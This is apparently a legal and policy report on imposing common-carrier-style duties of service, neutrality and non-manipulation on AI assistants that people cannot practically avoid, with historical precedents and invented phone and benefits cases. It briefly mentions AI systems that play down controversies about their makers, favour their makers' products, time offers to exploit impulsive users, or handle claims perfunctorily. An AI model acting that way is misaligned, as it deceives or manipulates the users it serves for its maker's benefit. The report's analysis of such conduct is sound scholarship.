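# Duties of conduct for AI intermediaries that people cannot practically avoid

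## What an AI intermediary is and what the three duties would require

An AI intermediary is an artificial intelligence system that stands between a person and the information, sellers, services or institutions the person wants to reach. Examples include a search engine that displays a written answer above its links and a phone assistant that orders groceries. Most people can ignore most such systems with little difficulty. A system is practically unavoidable for a person if refusing it would impose a burden or loss that most people in the same position would not or could not bear. For example, a chatbot is practically unavoidable for welfare claimants if the welfare office accepts claims only through it.

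The law has long placed special duties on some businesses that people depend on. English courts imposed a duty of equal treatment on inns from at least the fourteenth century, as Ramzanali and Rajan note in *AI Neutrality* (2026), and American law later put comparable duties on railways and telephone companies. Lawyers and regulators now ask whether AI intermediaries should have similar duties. Their proposals differ a good deal, but the three duties in question are to serve everyone who asks, to be neutral between the parties and viewpoints that the system puts before its users, and not to manipulate those users.

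### Where people meet an AI intermediary

The simplest form of AI intermediary is the answer that a search engine writes and places above its links. According to *Generative AI* (2026), a report by the French communications regulator Arcep, people who used to move from link to link now read one summary, which generally shows few sources, and how the system picks those sources remains largely opaque. Srinivasan writes in a blog post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that greater use of these answers is associated with fewer clicks on the pages below them. A publisher can therefore lose readers even if its search ranking stays the same.

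Technology companies also build assistants into products that people already use, so people encounter them without looking for them. Arcep lists Microsoft's Copilot in Windows and Edge, OpenAI's Atlas browser, and Meta's assistant in WhatsApp. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that AI now reaches people through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants, and that the United States never regulated the problems those older markets posed. On their account, an AI intermediary often gets its control over access from a position that a company already held.

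An agent goes further, because it acts for its user. The DRCF, a forum of four British regulators that includes the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes AI that responds to queries from agentic systems, which assess goals, plan the steps and carry them out. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes an assistant that, when asked for a meal, opens the food delivery app, selects the right dish and fills in the address. Given a shopping list, it orders each item through the supermarket's app, in a virtual window in the background. A user who delegates a purchase may not learn who the seller is until after paying, whereas someone who reads a slanted answer can still look elsewhere first. Arcep expects that an AI provider's commercial partnerships could come to guide such selections.

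Other systems are hard to avoid because an organisation makes people use them. An employer picks the software through which staff must request leave, or a housing office picks the assistant that takes applications. Vendors compete for the organisation's contract, not for the user, and the organisation may care more about the cost of each case than about how the system treats users. A user who dislikes the system can avoid it only by leaving the job or going without the housing. Competition between assistants therefore does little for these users, though it may protect phone owners quite well.

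### Models, applications and the choice of assistant

A product that looks like one thing to the user usually has at least two parts, a foundation model and an application. The foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many products, and the application is the chatbot, search page or agent that people use. Ramzanali and Rajan place these on top of two further layers, chips and cloud computing. OpenAI makes both the ChatGPT application and the GPT models inside it, but it also sells access to the models to other companies, which build their own applications on them. Sometimes two very large firms divide the work. *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* (Bhatia, 2026) reported that Apple uses models powered by Google's Gemini to help run its new Siri.

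The division matters when drafting a duty because the firm the user sees may not have caused the harm. Suppose an assistant keeps leaving one bookshop out of its answers. The cause could be the model's training, the application maker's instructions to the model, or the other components that Arcep describes, which fetch documents from outside databases and connect the model to third-party services. Only the first of these lies with the model's developer, so a rule that binds just the developer or just the application maker would miss some of the causes.

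Model developers can also treat their own customers well or badly. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a startup that makes a coding application, less than a week's notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Press reports had said that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, was buying the startup. Ramzanali and Rajan base their case for neutrality on this episode, noting that Anthropic sold a rival coding product. Their rule would protect application developers directly, and consumers only through them. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes a narrower rule for model providers, with duties only where observable evidence shows that a provider functions as a gatekeeper.

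Across the layers, choosing which assistant responds is separate from deciding what its answer contains. Srinivasan calls these decisions invocation and presentation. Buttons, defaults and wake words (the spoken phrases that start an assistant) determine invocation, and whoever controls them selects a service before the user has compared any. Presentation covers which sources the answer uses, whom it credits and whose products it puts first.

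Regulators have so far done more about invocation. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision that opens eleven features of Google's Android system to competing AI services. It did so under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on very large platforms. The Commission sorts the features into invocation, context (what the assistant can know about the user's situation), actions in apps and on the device, and access to computing resources. Google may no longer reserve the long press on the home button or the always-listening wake word for its own services, and it has until August 2027 to comply with most of the measures. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, judged the draft version well targeted because these access points determine whether an assistant can function effectively on an Android phone.

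None of that governs what the chosen assistant tells people, so a user with a free choice may still pick one that favours its maker. The US court that found Google had abused its search monopoly restricted exclusive default contracts for products including the Gemini app, but according to Srinivasan it did not address how assistants present information. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer and competition agency, had declined to impose a general duty of neutrality on how Google presents search results.

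### What each duty would add to ordinary law

A duty to serve obliges the provider to supply anyone who asks, on reasonable terms, unless it has a recognised ground for refusal. The provider owes this duty to would-be users, meaning people it has turned away or suspended and people who cannot afford an unreasonable price. Ordinary law leaves a firm largely free to choose its customers. Discrimination law prohibits refusal for certain reasons, such as race, sex or disability (the list and the trades it covers vary by country). Otherwise, a company can usually drop a customer because the account loses money, or for no stated reason. Under a duty to serve, the company would have to justify the refusal. Some justifications are easy to accept. For example, Ramzanali and Rajan, writing about access to models, would let providers refuse criminal groups and slow down spammers.

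*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses an objection from American competition law, which recognises no general duty to aid rivals. The usual authority is the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* decision. The objection has force when a company demands access to another company's platform for its agent. It is much weaker against a duty owed to individuals, because a person applying for a benefit or asking for directions is not competing with anyone.

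Neutrality obliges the provider not to favour some parties or viewpoints over others without a justified reason. The provider owes this duty to the parties that users reach through the system, who may never use it themselves. Between businesses, neutrality means that the assistant treats similarly placed sellers and publishers alike. The typical breach is self-preference, where the assistant favours the provider's own products or those of firms the provider has invested in. On contested political questions, neutrality means even-handedness between viewpoints, which is harder to define because there is no measure like price or delivery time for deciding which answer should come first. Some conduct falls between these two categories. For example, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that created them, which is a kind of self-preference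 that protects the company's reputation.

Most firms have no duty to be neutral. A supermarket may put its own brand at eye level and a newspaper may back a party, and neither breaks the law on deception if what it tells people is true. EU law is already stricter for the "gatekeepers" that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act, and *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that their duties include limits on self-preference. A general duty on unavoidable AI intermediaries would apply beyond those designated services and beyond commerce. It would still allow unequal results that have a justified reason, such as a user's request for the nearest pharmacy or wish to keep buying from their usual shop.

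The duty not to manipulate protects current users. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving reasons that the person can weigh. It need not involve a false statement. For example, an assistant might detect that a user buys impulsively late at night and hold back accurate offers until then. Existing law covers part of this. In March 2026 the British regulator, the CMA, published *Agentic AI and consumers* and guidance for businesses. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reads both as making clear that consumer-protection rules apply to an AI agent's conduct just as they do to a human's. At an event in Parliament described in the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, Karen Croxson of the CMA likewise said that businesses remain responsible for what their agents say and do. British and EU consumer law also covers some kinds of undue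 pressure, so it applies to some manipulation that involves no false statement. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or exploitative uses as well, though *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes its targets as narrowly defined.

Disclosure can satisfy the duty of non-manipulation without satisfying the duty of neutrality. If an assistant lists its maker's taxi service first and tells the user why, it hides nothing from the user but still disadvantages the other taxi firm. Some writers want more than either duty requires. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes designing conversational assistants as fiduciaries, bound by a duty of loyalty like a doctor or a lawyer, and responds to the objection that assistants are tools, which owe nobody care or loyalty. A duty of loyalty would require an assistant to recommend the better taxi even when its maker earned nothing from the ride,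 which a duty of non-manipulation alone would not.

### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented.

**The phone assistant.** A manufacturer sells a popular phone with its own assistant preinstalled. The side button and the wake word start only this assistant. It answers questions on anything from recipes to elections and buys things such as groceries, train tickets and taxi rides. The manufacturer licenses the foundation model from another company. It also owns an online shop, holds a stake in a food delivery firm and takes commission from some sellers. Owners of the phone can install a competing assistant, but it cannot respond to the wake word or act inside other apps. The manufacturer suspends accounts that its software flags for abuse.

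A regional office that pays housing and disability benefits has closed its counters and its telephone line. Claimants now deal with a single AI assistant, which a contractor built on another company's foundation model. The assistant asks about income and health, tells people which benefits they may be entitled to, and files the claim. The contract rewards the contractor for short conversations. If the system locks a claimant's account, the claimant has nowhere else to apply. The assistant sells nothing, but it can omit a benefit or name some advice charities and leave out others. Claimants also ask it about a disputed plan to cut payments.

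### Who wants utility-style treatment of AI

Several legal scholars want to regulate parts of the AI industry with the tools of public utility law, the body of rules for businesses that supply essential services. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) made an early and influential case for this, and *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) is a primer on those tools and their use for AI. Matt Huber and Holly Buck also argue for utility regulation in Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025). In *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, Bryson answers yes and wants treaties to regulate them across borders. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water, though that doesn't necessarily mean he wants a utility's legal duties.

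The main opponents are Goldstein and Salib (2026). In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, they deny that the industry has the structure that would justify such rules, and they think utility-style control of prices and quality would be especially harmful. Cohen, in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, examines the promise and limits of the utility model and asks what a public utility is.

Much of this dispute concerns the market for foundation models, and Goldstein and Salib confine their analysis to it. Even if they are right about that market, the claimants in the benefits office could still have only one assistant available to them. Sitaraman's term "functional monopoly" fits their situation better. It covers a firm that has an effective monopoly over some set of users, or whose users would find it too costly to switch.

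## What the law demanded of carriers, inns and utilities, and why

A claimant who can reach a benefits office only through one assistant is in a similar position to some earlier customers of inns and warehouses. A traveller at nightfall might find only one inn, and in 1810 only one company could lawfully store the wine that a merchant imported into London. The law gave both the traveller and the merchant rights that ordinary customers lacked, but it is less clear that it did so because they had no alternative. Judges often mentioned lack of choice when they explained the duties these businesses owed, but they seldom used it to decide which businesses owed them. The precedents therefore strongly support the argument that an AI system should owe duties because people cannot avoid it, but they give weaker support for using unavoidability to decide which systems owe them.

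### From a ferryman to the telephone

In 1348 a ferryman on the Humber, in northern England, overloaded his boat and a customer's mare died. The owner sued in the King's Bench, one of the royal courts. Ray explains in *Off the Rails* (2024) that the claim fitted neither kind of action the court normally heard. A claim for this sort of broken promise required a sealed document, which the owner did not have, and a claim for a wrong required violence, which the ferryman had not used. The court allowed the claim anyway and treated the overloading itself as the wrong. Because the ferryman had accepted the mare, the case established a duty to take care of what one carries, but not a duty to accept customers.

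For centuries, a person who sued over a badly done job usually had to show that the defendant had made a specific promise. In 1441 a court dismissed a claim against a horse surgeon whose medicines had allegedly killed a horse, because the owner had not shown that the surgeon had made a promise or was a "common" surgeon. A common or public calling was a trade that someone offered to the public as a business, and the courts treated that open offer as a promise in itself. This is the origin of holding out, the idea that a business takes on duties by presenting itself as open to all. Blackstone's eighteenth-century survey of English law lists innkeepers, carriers, farriers and tailors among those who owed care for this reason.

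Historians disagree about whether all of these trades also had to serve everyone, or only innkeepers and sellers of food and drink. By 1694, at least, an English court had held a carrier liable for refusing goods. The special category then shrank, as trading with the general public became the normal way to run a business and the law of negligence grew to cover careless surgeons and tailors independently of the old rule. Only carriers and innkeepers kept their special duties.

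In the nineteenth century, courts put similar duties on companies that had accepted a franchise, a privilege that only government can grant. Some had a legal monopoly, while others could dig up the streets, receive public money, or use eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use. Gas and water companies belonged to this group. Railways were both carriers and franchise holders, because they carried goods for the public over land they had often acquired with the state's help.

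The telegraph also depended on public privileges. In 1860 the U.S. Congress passed the Pacific Telegraph Act, which supported a line to the west coast with a right of way and a government contract. The Act opened the line to all citizens who paid. According to the text that History of Information reproduces, messages "shall be impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", except that government dispatches went first. Congress required this neutrality even though it had not granted the company a monopoly. A telegraph operator could comply by sending each message in turn, but an AI assistant could not use order of arrival to decide which of forty plumbers to recommend.

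American law went further in 1877, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld price limits on businesses that held no franchise of the kind just described. The case, *Munn v. Illinois*, concerned the maximum charges Illinois had set for storing grain in Chicago's elevators. Chief Justice Waite relied on a seventeenth-century treatise by the English judge Matthew Hale, who had written that property "affected with a public interest" is no longer purely private. Waite also noted that nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed their prices with one another, and that a large part of the West's grain had to pass through those elevators on its way to the Atlantic coast. He thought this could amount to a "virtual" monopoly. Justice Field objected in dissent that the state had given the owners nothing. He argued that if public interest in a business were enough, the state could also regulate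 the price of calico gowns or city mansions.

The U.S. Supreme Court soon stopped relying on monopoly to justify such regulation. In *Brass v. North Dakota* (1894), it upheld similar rules for small country grain elevators that faced plenty of competition. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), it abandoned the test altogether, saying that "affected with a public interest" meant only that a state may regulate a business for the public good. American legislatures have since had wide freedom to regulate prices and terms without showing that a business resembles a railway, though laws that affect speech face separate limits.

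By that time, these duties came mostly from statutes. *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Tech Policy Press) recounts that the railways had charged more per mile for short local routes than for long ones and had made secret deals with favoured customers. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required reasonable charges, banned unjust discrimination and undue preference, made railways publish their rates, and set up a commission to supervise them. The Communications Act of 1934 applied much the same scheme to telephone and telegraph companies, which had to provide service on reasonable request, at just and reasonable charges and without unreasonable discrimination. *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) adds that the federal regulator can also require carriers to connect their networks. Customers could now check a published rate and complain to a regulator, instead of having to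 wait for a refusal and then sue.

### What each business owed

The duty to serve is clearest in *Rex v. Ivens*, an English case of 1835. An innkeeper had turned away a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. Judge Coleridge held that the hour was no excuse, since a traveller needs an inn most when it is late and the roads are bad. But an innkeeper could refuse a guest who misbehaved, and a carrier could refuse service if it had no room. In an American steamboat case of the same year, Justice Story also allowed the owners to refuse passengers of "doubtful" or "suspicious" character, a loose standard best avoided in modern drafting. Ricks and Sitaraman, in *What Centuries of Common Law Can Teach Us About Regulating Social Media*, give narrower grounds for refusal: illegal behaviour, harm to users, and danger to the service itself.

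In *Messenger v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1874), a customer sued a railway that had given some companies better rates than others. A New Jersey court ruled for the customer and demanded "perfect impartiality" from a company that held a public franchise. The duty to offer equal terms still allowed different prices for different services. As Ray points out, a hotel can charge more for a better room so long as it offers that room to everyone on the same terms.

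Ray also distinguishes customers from suppliers, which matters a great deal for AI. On his reading, the old law guaranteed equal treatment to people who paid for a service and gave nothing to those whose goods or content the service passed on. He therefore thinks an internet provider must accept every subscriber but may choose which websites to carry. A website that pays for inclusion becomes a customer and can demand the same deal as other websites. Applied to the invented phone assistant, this rule would protect the phone's owner and any seller who pays commission, but not the bookshop that the assistant never mentions. A duty of neutrality towards that bookshop would need a statute. Ray makes one exception, for a company that holds the only franchise in an area. He thinks it may have no right to block websites, because its customers could not reach them any other way.

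The leading case on reasonable charges is *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), which concerned London wine merchants. Parliament had authorised only the London Dock Company to store imported wine. Lord Ellenborough held that a company that takes the benefit of a monopoly must perform the duty attached to it "on reasonable terms". He suggested that the duty might end if the Crown licensed other warehouses.

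The same judgment contains an early rule on continuity. Ellenborough concluded that the company could not escape the price limit by putting its buildings to another use while they remained the only places where merchants could take their wine. Congress applied a related idea to telephone and telegraph companies in 1943 by requiring them to get the regulator's approval before ending service to a community. Detailed rules on disconnection later protected individual households too.

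Carriers and innkeepers had to make good nearly any loss of a customer's goods, even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Chief Justice Holt's reason in *Lane v. Cotton* (1701) was that a dishonest carrier could arrange a robbery, or pretend that one had happened, and the customer would have no way to prove it. In 1865, a New York court applied much the same reasoning to hotel guests.

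American courts refused to extend this rule to the telegraph. In *Primrose v. Western Union* (1894), the Supreme Court reasoned that a telegraph company never has custody of anything it could steal. An assistant that passes on information looks more like a telegraph than a wagon, so the precedents give little support for strict liability. Holt's concern about proof still applies, because if the benefits assistant loses part of a claim, the contractor can look inside the system to find out why but the claimant cannot. A drafter could address that more narrowly than with strict liability, for instance by making the contractor keep records and show that it took care.

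### Why a carrier could not disclaim its duties

These duties would have done little for customers if a company could cancel them in the small print. In *Railroad Company v. Lockwood* (1873), a railway's negligence injured a cattle drover who was travelling with his animals on a pass. He had signed an agreement releasing the railway from liability for any injury, but the Supreme Court refused to enforce the release. Justice Bradley observed that a carrier and its customer do not bargain as equals, because a single customer is in no position to haggle or go to court and in most cases must sign what the carrier presents or give up his business.

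That is close to the definition of practical unavoidability used in this report. However, everyone in *Lockwood* already accepted that the railway was a common carrier. The court considered the customer's lack of choice in deciding what the railway could put in its contract, not whether it was a carrier.

*Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) took the reasoning beyond transport. A hospital had admitted a patient on condition that he sign away any claim for negligence. California's Supreme Court struck down the release and listed six features of agreements that affect the public interest:

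- the business is of a type suitable for public regulation;
- its service is of great importance to the public, and often a practical necessity for some people;
- it offers the service to anyone who seeks it, or at least to anyone who meets set standards;
- its bargaining position is much stronger than the customer's;
- it uses a standard contract with no option to pay more for protection against negligence;
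- the customer's person or property is under its control.

An agreement need not have all six. This decision may be the most useful of the older ones for AI intermediaries, because it makes necessity part of the test and does not require a franchise, a monopoly or a vehicle. Under its reasoning, a notice to claimants disclaiming responsibility for the benefits assistant's mistakes would probably be invalid. However, the decision concerns releases from liability and does not oblige anyone to provide a service.

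The option to pay for more protection had already mattered in telegraph cases. In 1866 a New York court considered a telegraphed order for $700 worth of gold that had arrived as an order for $7,000. The company had offered to repeat or insure messages to guard against such errors, and its form limited its liability to senders who declined. These senders had declined, so the court ruled for the company. An assistant's maker could try a similar defence if it offered users a real choice of human checking. The defence would be weaker if users' only alternative was to go without the service.

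### Why these businesses and not others

Writers have tried for more than a century to explain who had to meet these duties. The two leading American commentators of the early twentieth century disagreed. According to Candeub, Charles Burdick thought the duties fell on businesses that held themselves out as open to the public, while Bruce Wyman thought they fell on businesses with monopoly power.

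If Burdick was right, these duties did not depend on customers lacking a choice. Holt said in 1701 that an innkeeper was liable to a robbed guest even if there were several other inns on the road, and Ray found no evidence that the law ever treated inns with competitors differently. But in 1849 a Georgia court refused to treat a health resort as an inn, because its guests came for a season and could settle terms in advance.

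The weakness of this explanation is that a company can try to escape the duties by not making a general offer. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia has said that a carrier is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whom to deal with. Another appeals court found that social media firms had never acted as common carriers, partly because users must accept their terms of service. Ricks and Sitaraman answer that the old carriers had terms of service too. Their answer seems right about conditions that apply to every customer alike, but it does not help against a company that actually picks its customers.

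Ray argues that there were two separate bodies of law and that later judges confused them. Carriers and innkeepers owed their duties because they held themselves out to the public and took custody of goods, transported passengers or lodged travellers. Their customers were vulnerable, and they had unusual opportunities to exploit them. Utilities owed their duties because they had accepted a franchise, which Ray describes as a bargain in which the company gets a public privilege and must serve the public in return. Carriers and innkeepers had to meet the strict standard of care, while utilities had to accept control of their prices. His best evidence is the telegraph cases, in which the courts made telegraph companies serve everyone but would not make them insure the messages.

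On this account, it matters little whether people can avoid using a service. A Pennsylvania court said in 1855 that the public has no more claim on a railway built entirely on its owner's land than on any other private improvement. By that logic, the owner could turn people away even if there were no other railway in the area. Ray concludes that cable companies and internet providers are common carriers because they use public rights of way or radio frequencies. He argues that social media companies are not common carriers because they have neither custody of anyone's goods nor a franchise.

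Ray argues against using market power as the test for carrier duties. He says natural monopoly explains why governments granted franchises to gas and water companies, but the companies' duties began only when they accepted the grant. The *Munn* majority quoted Hale, who wrote that the only wharf in a port must serve everyone, but Ray replies that Hale was discussing ports that belonged in the first instance to the king and so were not purely private property. Apart from that passage, Ray finds no earlier court that imposed carrier duties on a business solely because of its market power. He adds that the Supreme Court gave up *Munn*'s test in 1934.

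The historical case is strong, but it proves less than it might seem to. Ray wants to know what counted as a common carrier when the United States ratified the Bill of Rights in 1791 and the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868, because carriers may have weaker free-speech rights than other companies. He therefore sets aside statutory definitions and treats *Munn* as a mistake. A legislature deciding whether to regulate benefits software doesn't have to limit itself to what counted as a common carrier in 1868. Legislatures have often gone further than the common law. American states, for instance, began passing public accommodations laws in 1865, especially to secure equal access for Black citizens.

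Some of Ray's own cases also support the opposite view. Ellenborough based the dock company's duties on merchants having nowhere else to go, and he thought the duties might end once they did. The grant created the monopoly, but the price seems to have been unfair because merchants had no alternative. Coleridge likewise reasoned that innkeepers had a duty because a refusal could leave someone on a dangerous road at night. Ray acknowledges that this reason alone would bind only an inn with a local monopoly, but the courts adopted a broader rule that covered every inn. Ray does not explain why, but such a rule is much easier to apply, because neither the traveller nor the innkeeper has to work out whether there is another bed within reach.

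Candeub, who had been co-counsel in suits against Twitter, gives market power a larger role. In his view, strict liability protected consumers who often had no choice of carrier or inn. He sees common carriage as a deal in which government tolerates a dominant company and gives it legal benefits, sometimes including protection from lawsuits, in exchange for something valuable to the public, such as a communications network open to all. He counts Section 230, the American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, as the government's side of such a deal.

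Ray objects that Candeub has the order backwards, since telephone companies received legal immunities because they already had to serve everyone. Franchises also went to particular companies and gave them an advantage over rivals, whereas Section 230 protects a whole industry. If any legal benefit were enough, Congress could make a business a common carrier without its consent by passing a law in its favour. Ray's argument is stronger. Even on Candeub's theory, unavoidability alone would not be enough, because the business must also receive a benefit from the government.

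Sitaraman describes the old test as a matter of family resemblance, in which judges and legislators compared a new business with those already regulated, and he rejects the search for one decisive feature. The regulated businesses tended to supply services that people needed for many other activities. They also usually faced limited competition, whether because of natural monopoly, network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it) or the functional monopoly described earlier. His examples include banks, pipelines, blacksmiths and slaughterhouses. A Kentucky court reasoned this way when, as Ricks and Sitaraman note, it declared a telephone company a common carrier within five years of the telephone's invention. They use the same method to answer the objection that social media companies "carry" nothing, since wharves and inns carried nothing either. Google also raised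 that objection when Ohio's attorney general sued it.

Reasonable people can compare the same business with the same precedents and still disagree. Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, argues that common carriage law is a set of different regimes that arose in particular technical and social circumstances, not a coherent whole. He thinks the label distracts from the real decision about what government should control. Yoo (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, suspects that supporters of social media regulation want some vague benefit from the doctrine's long history. "Public utility" has a similar problem. Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, notes that scholars use the term for a type of resource, a type of regulation, or both, which leaves unclear what such regulation should require of generative AI.

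The explanations give different answers for the two invented cases.

| Explanation | Is unavoidability enough? | Phone assistant | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding out | No, and it is not needed | Probably covered, since anyone can buy the phone | Probably covered, since anyone may apply |
| Public franchise | No | Not covered | Arguable |
| Market power | Nearly | Depends on how easily owners can switch | Covered |
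| Family resemblance | No, but it counts heavily | Arguable | Strong case |

The benefits contractor is a hard case under the franchise theory. It receives public money, and a government office has made it the only route to a public service. In 1869 Nevada's Supreme Court held that a railway had to serve everyone, and that taxpayers could therefore be made to support it. But governments buy software and furniture without treating the sellers as utilities. The best argument for treating this contractor differently is that the office closed its counters and telephone line, so the contract gave the company control over access as well as a fee.

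### A duty owed to people who cannot choose their representative

American labour law offers another comparison. When a majority of workers in a unit choose a union, only that union may bargain for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it, and no individual worker can appoint a different representative.

In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), the union for locomotive firemen excluded Black workers from membership and had negotiated an agreement that restricted their jobs. Steele, a Black fireman, sued. The statute that gave the union exclusive power to represent the firemen did not mention any duty to workers like him, but the Supreme Court inferred one from that power. A union with such power must represent all the workers fairly, impartially and in good faith. It could still agree to terms that favoured some workers over others for relevant reasons, such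 as seniority or skill, but not because of race.

*Vaca v. Sipes* (1967) set the standard for everyday cases. A meatpacking company had dismissed a worker with high blood pressure. His union pursued his complaint through several stages and paid for a new medical examination, then dropped the case before arbitration when the result went against him. The Supreme Court found no breach, because a union fails in its duty only if its conduct is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. It may not ignore a worker's good complaint or handle it perfunctorily, but it need not take every complaint to arbitration.

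Neither Ray nor Ricks and Sitaraman use these cases, and applying them to AI is an analogy, not existing law. The analogy fits the benefits assistant quite well. Claimants must act through a single system they did not choose, and a contractor paid for short conversations has a reason to handle difficult claims in the perfunctory way that *Vaca* forbids. The standard is also realistic because it would let the assistant make honest mistakes and tell people they do not qualify, while prohibiting it from dropping a claim for no good reason.

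The comparison is weaker in other respects. A union exists to represent workers, who can vote it out, whereas the contractor works for the office and claimants have no vote. This may justify a stricter duty than the one in *Vaca*, which many workers find hard to enforce. The union's duty also rests on a power that the law made exclusive, so it better supports binding an assistant that a public body has imposed on people than a phone assistant that became hard to avoid through commercial success.

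## How to decide whether an AI service is practically unavoidable

As the union comparison suggests, anyone drafting a duty needs to know both whether a service is hard to avoid and how it became so. It may dominate its market, or come as the default on a device people already own. Leaving it may be too burdensome. Or a third party, such as an employer or a government agency, may require people to use it.

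### What to measure

| Why people can't avoid the service | What to measure | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Market share, and the share of users who also use a rival | People may use only one service because they like it |
| Default placement | Time needed to opt out, and the share of people who try and succeed | The replacement may do less than the default |
| Switching costs | Rate of leaving after the service gets worse | Users may not notice the decline |
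| Imposition | Share of tasks with no other channel | An average can hide one essential task |

Market share means little unless we know how many users also use a rival, a practice economists call multi-homing. Suppose 80 of every 100 people use assistant A, and 60 of those 80 also used assistant B last month. At most 20 people rely on A alone, and some of them could readily start using B. But a survey should ask about particular tasks, because someone who uses one assistant for recipes and another for tax questions may have no good substitute for either.

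For defaults, the time to opt out should be measured until the user has a replacement that works about as well. The owner of the invented phone can install a competing assistant in two minutes, but that assistant will never answer to the wake word or act inside other apps. The European Commission's *DMA Review*, which covers the first two years of the Digital Markets Act, found that alternative browsers and search engines such as Ecosia and DuckDuckGo gained users after gatekeepers began showing choice screens. Many people had apparently been using the default without preferring it. The review relies partly on the smaller firms' own reports, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

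Switching costs include whatever a user has to leave behind, such as saved conversations, connected accounts and the assistant's record of their preferences. Businesses can face larger ones. Windsurf, the coding startup that lost direct access to Claude, had fine-tuned the Anthropic model its users received by default, according to Ramzanali and Rajan. Fine-tuning means training a model further for a particular purpose, and a company that changes models usually has to do that work again. Switching costs are easier to judge from how many customers leave after a price rise, a long outage or a visible drop in quality than from how many leave in normal times, when customers may stay because they are satisfied.

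### A price test in numbers

Competition economists have a simple test for whether customers can restrain a provider by leaving. They calculate how many customers the provider could lose before a price rise became unprofitable, then compare that with how many would actually leave.

Suppose 1,000 people each pay €20 a month for an assistant, and serving each of them costs €8. The provider earns €12 per customer, a margin of 60%, for a total monthly profit of €12,000. It then raises the price by 5%, to €21, and earns €13 on each customer who stays. The increase is still profitable if 76 customers leave, because the provider earns €12,012 from the other 924, but if 77 leave, profit falls to €11,999.

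In general, let *t* be the price rise and *m* the original margin, both as shares of the original price, and let *L* be the share of customers lost. The rise pays if

(1 − *L*)(*m* + *t*) > *m*, which means *L* < *t*/(*t* + *m*).

With *t* = 5% and *m* = 60%, the limit is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. If only 3% of customers would leave, the provider can raise its price profitably and its customers have little protection. If 15% would leave, the risk of losing them should restrain the provider.

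The margin here is the price minus the cost that the provider saves when a customer leaves, not the company's overall profit. A company can earn a healthy margin on each subscription and still lose money after paying for research and training. Ramzanali and Rajan note that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted net losses in the billions, but those losses don't establish the margin on a subscription. Using overall profit would give a wrong or meaningless limit.

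A bigger difficulty is that the calculation treats all customers as one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 customers are blind and only this assistant works properly with their screen readers. A general price rise might drive away 90 of the others, or 9% of all customers, which is enough to make the rise unprofitable. The customers who can leave then protect those who cannot. But if the provider can raise the price for the blind customers alone, they lose that protection. AI services can tailor prices and answers to individual users, so an analyst should run the test separately for any group that the provider can identify and treat differently.

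### When the service is free

A 5% price rise on a free service is zero, so the analyst replaces it with a small but lasting fall in quality, such as more advertising, slower answers, weaker privacy or a cheaper and less accurate model. This benefits the provider by raising its revenue per user or cutting its costs.

The calculation is almost the same for a free assistant. Suppose it earns 50 cents a month from each user after costs, and adding more sponsored suggestions would raise that to 55 cents. The change is profitable if the provider loses less than 5/(5 + 50) of its users, or about 9.1%.

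The real loss of users is harder to estimate for a drop in quality than for a price rise, because people notice a higher bill more readily than a worse answer. If an assistant quietly begins to favour sellers that pay commission, few users may leave because few of them know, and this would not establish that they depend on it. The analyst should therefore use a decline that users can see, such as a longer wait or an extra advertisement. Outages are useful too, because they show whether people go to a rival, use an older method or give up on the task.

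### Testing the benefits office

None of these tests works for the invented benefits office. Claimants pay nothing, and almost none of them would leave if the assistant got worse, because leaving means going without the benefit. The contractor might hold only 2% of the national market for government chatbots, which would look harmless in a competition inquiry. For an imposed system, the analyst has to list the tasks and find out which ones a person can complete another way.

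Suppose the office receives 10,000 requests a month. Of these, 4,000 are new claims, 3,000 report a change in income or health, 2,500 are general questions and 500 are complaints. Advice charities can answer the general questions, and an outside ombudsman takes complaints by post. The remaining 7,000 requests, or 70%, can be made only through the assistant.

The share with no other channel is a useful summary, but the decision should depend on what happens to a person who refuses to use the service. Someone entitled to €800 a month in housing benefit loses all of it by refusing to use the assistant, and most people who qualify could not afford that. The assistant is therefore practically unavoidable for claims and changes of circumstances. If the office began to accept changes by post, the share with no other channel would fall from 70% to 40%, but a new claimant would still have to use the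 assistant to get the benefit.

The office might answer that it offers a paper form. An official assessing that answer should have people try the form, and record how many finish and how long it takes. If a claim takes two weeks through the assistant and ten by post, a claimant who chooses paper waits eight extra weeks for nearly €1,500 of rent support. Few tenants could wait that long, so the form would not be a real alternative. Having a charity worker file the claim through the same assistant is not an alternative either, though it may greatly help someone who cannot use the system alone.

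On this test, people seem able to avoid using the assistant for general questions, except while they are making a claim. If the assistant leaves out a benefit during a claim, the person has no reason to ask a charity about it. A duty should therefore cover the advice the assistant gives during a claim, even though the same advice is available elsewhere.

### The Digital Markets Act's thresholds

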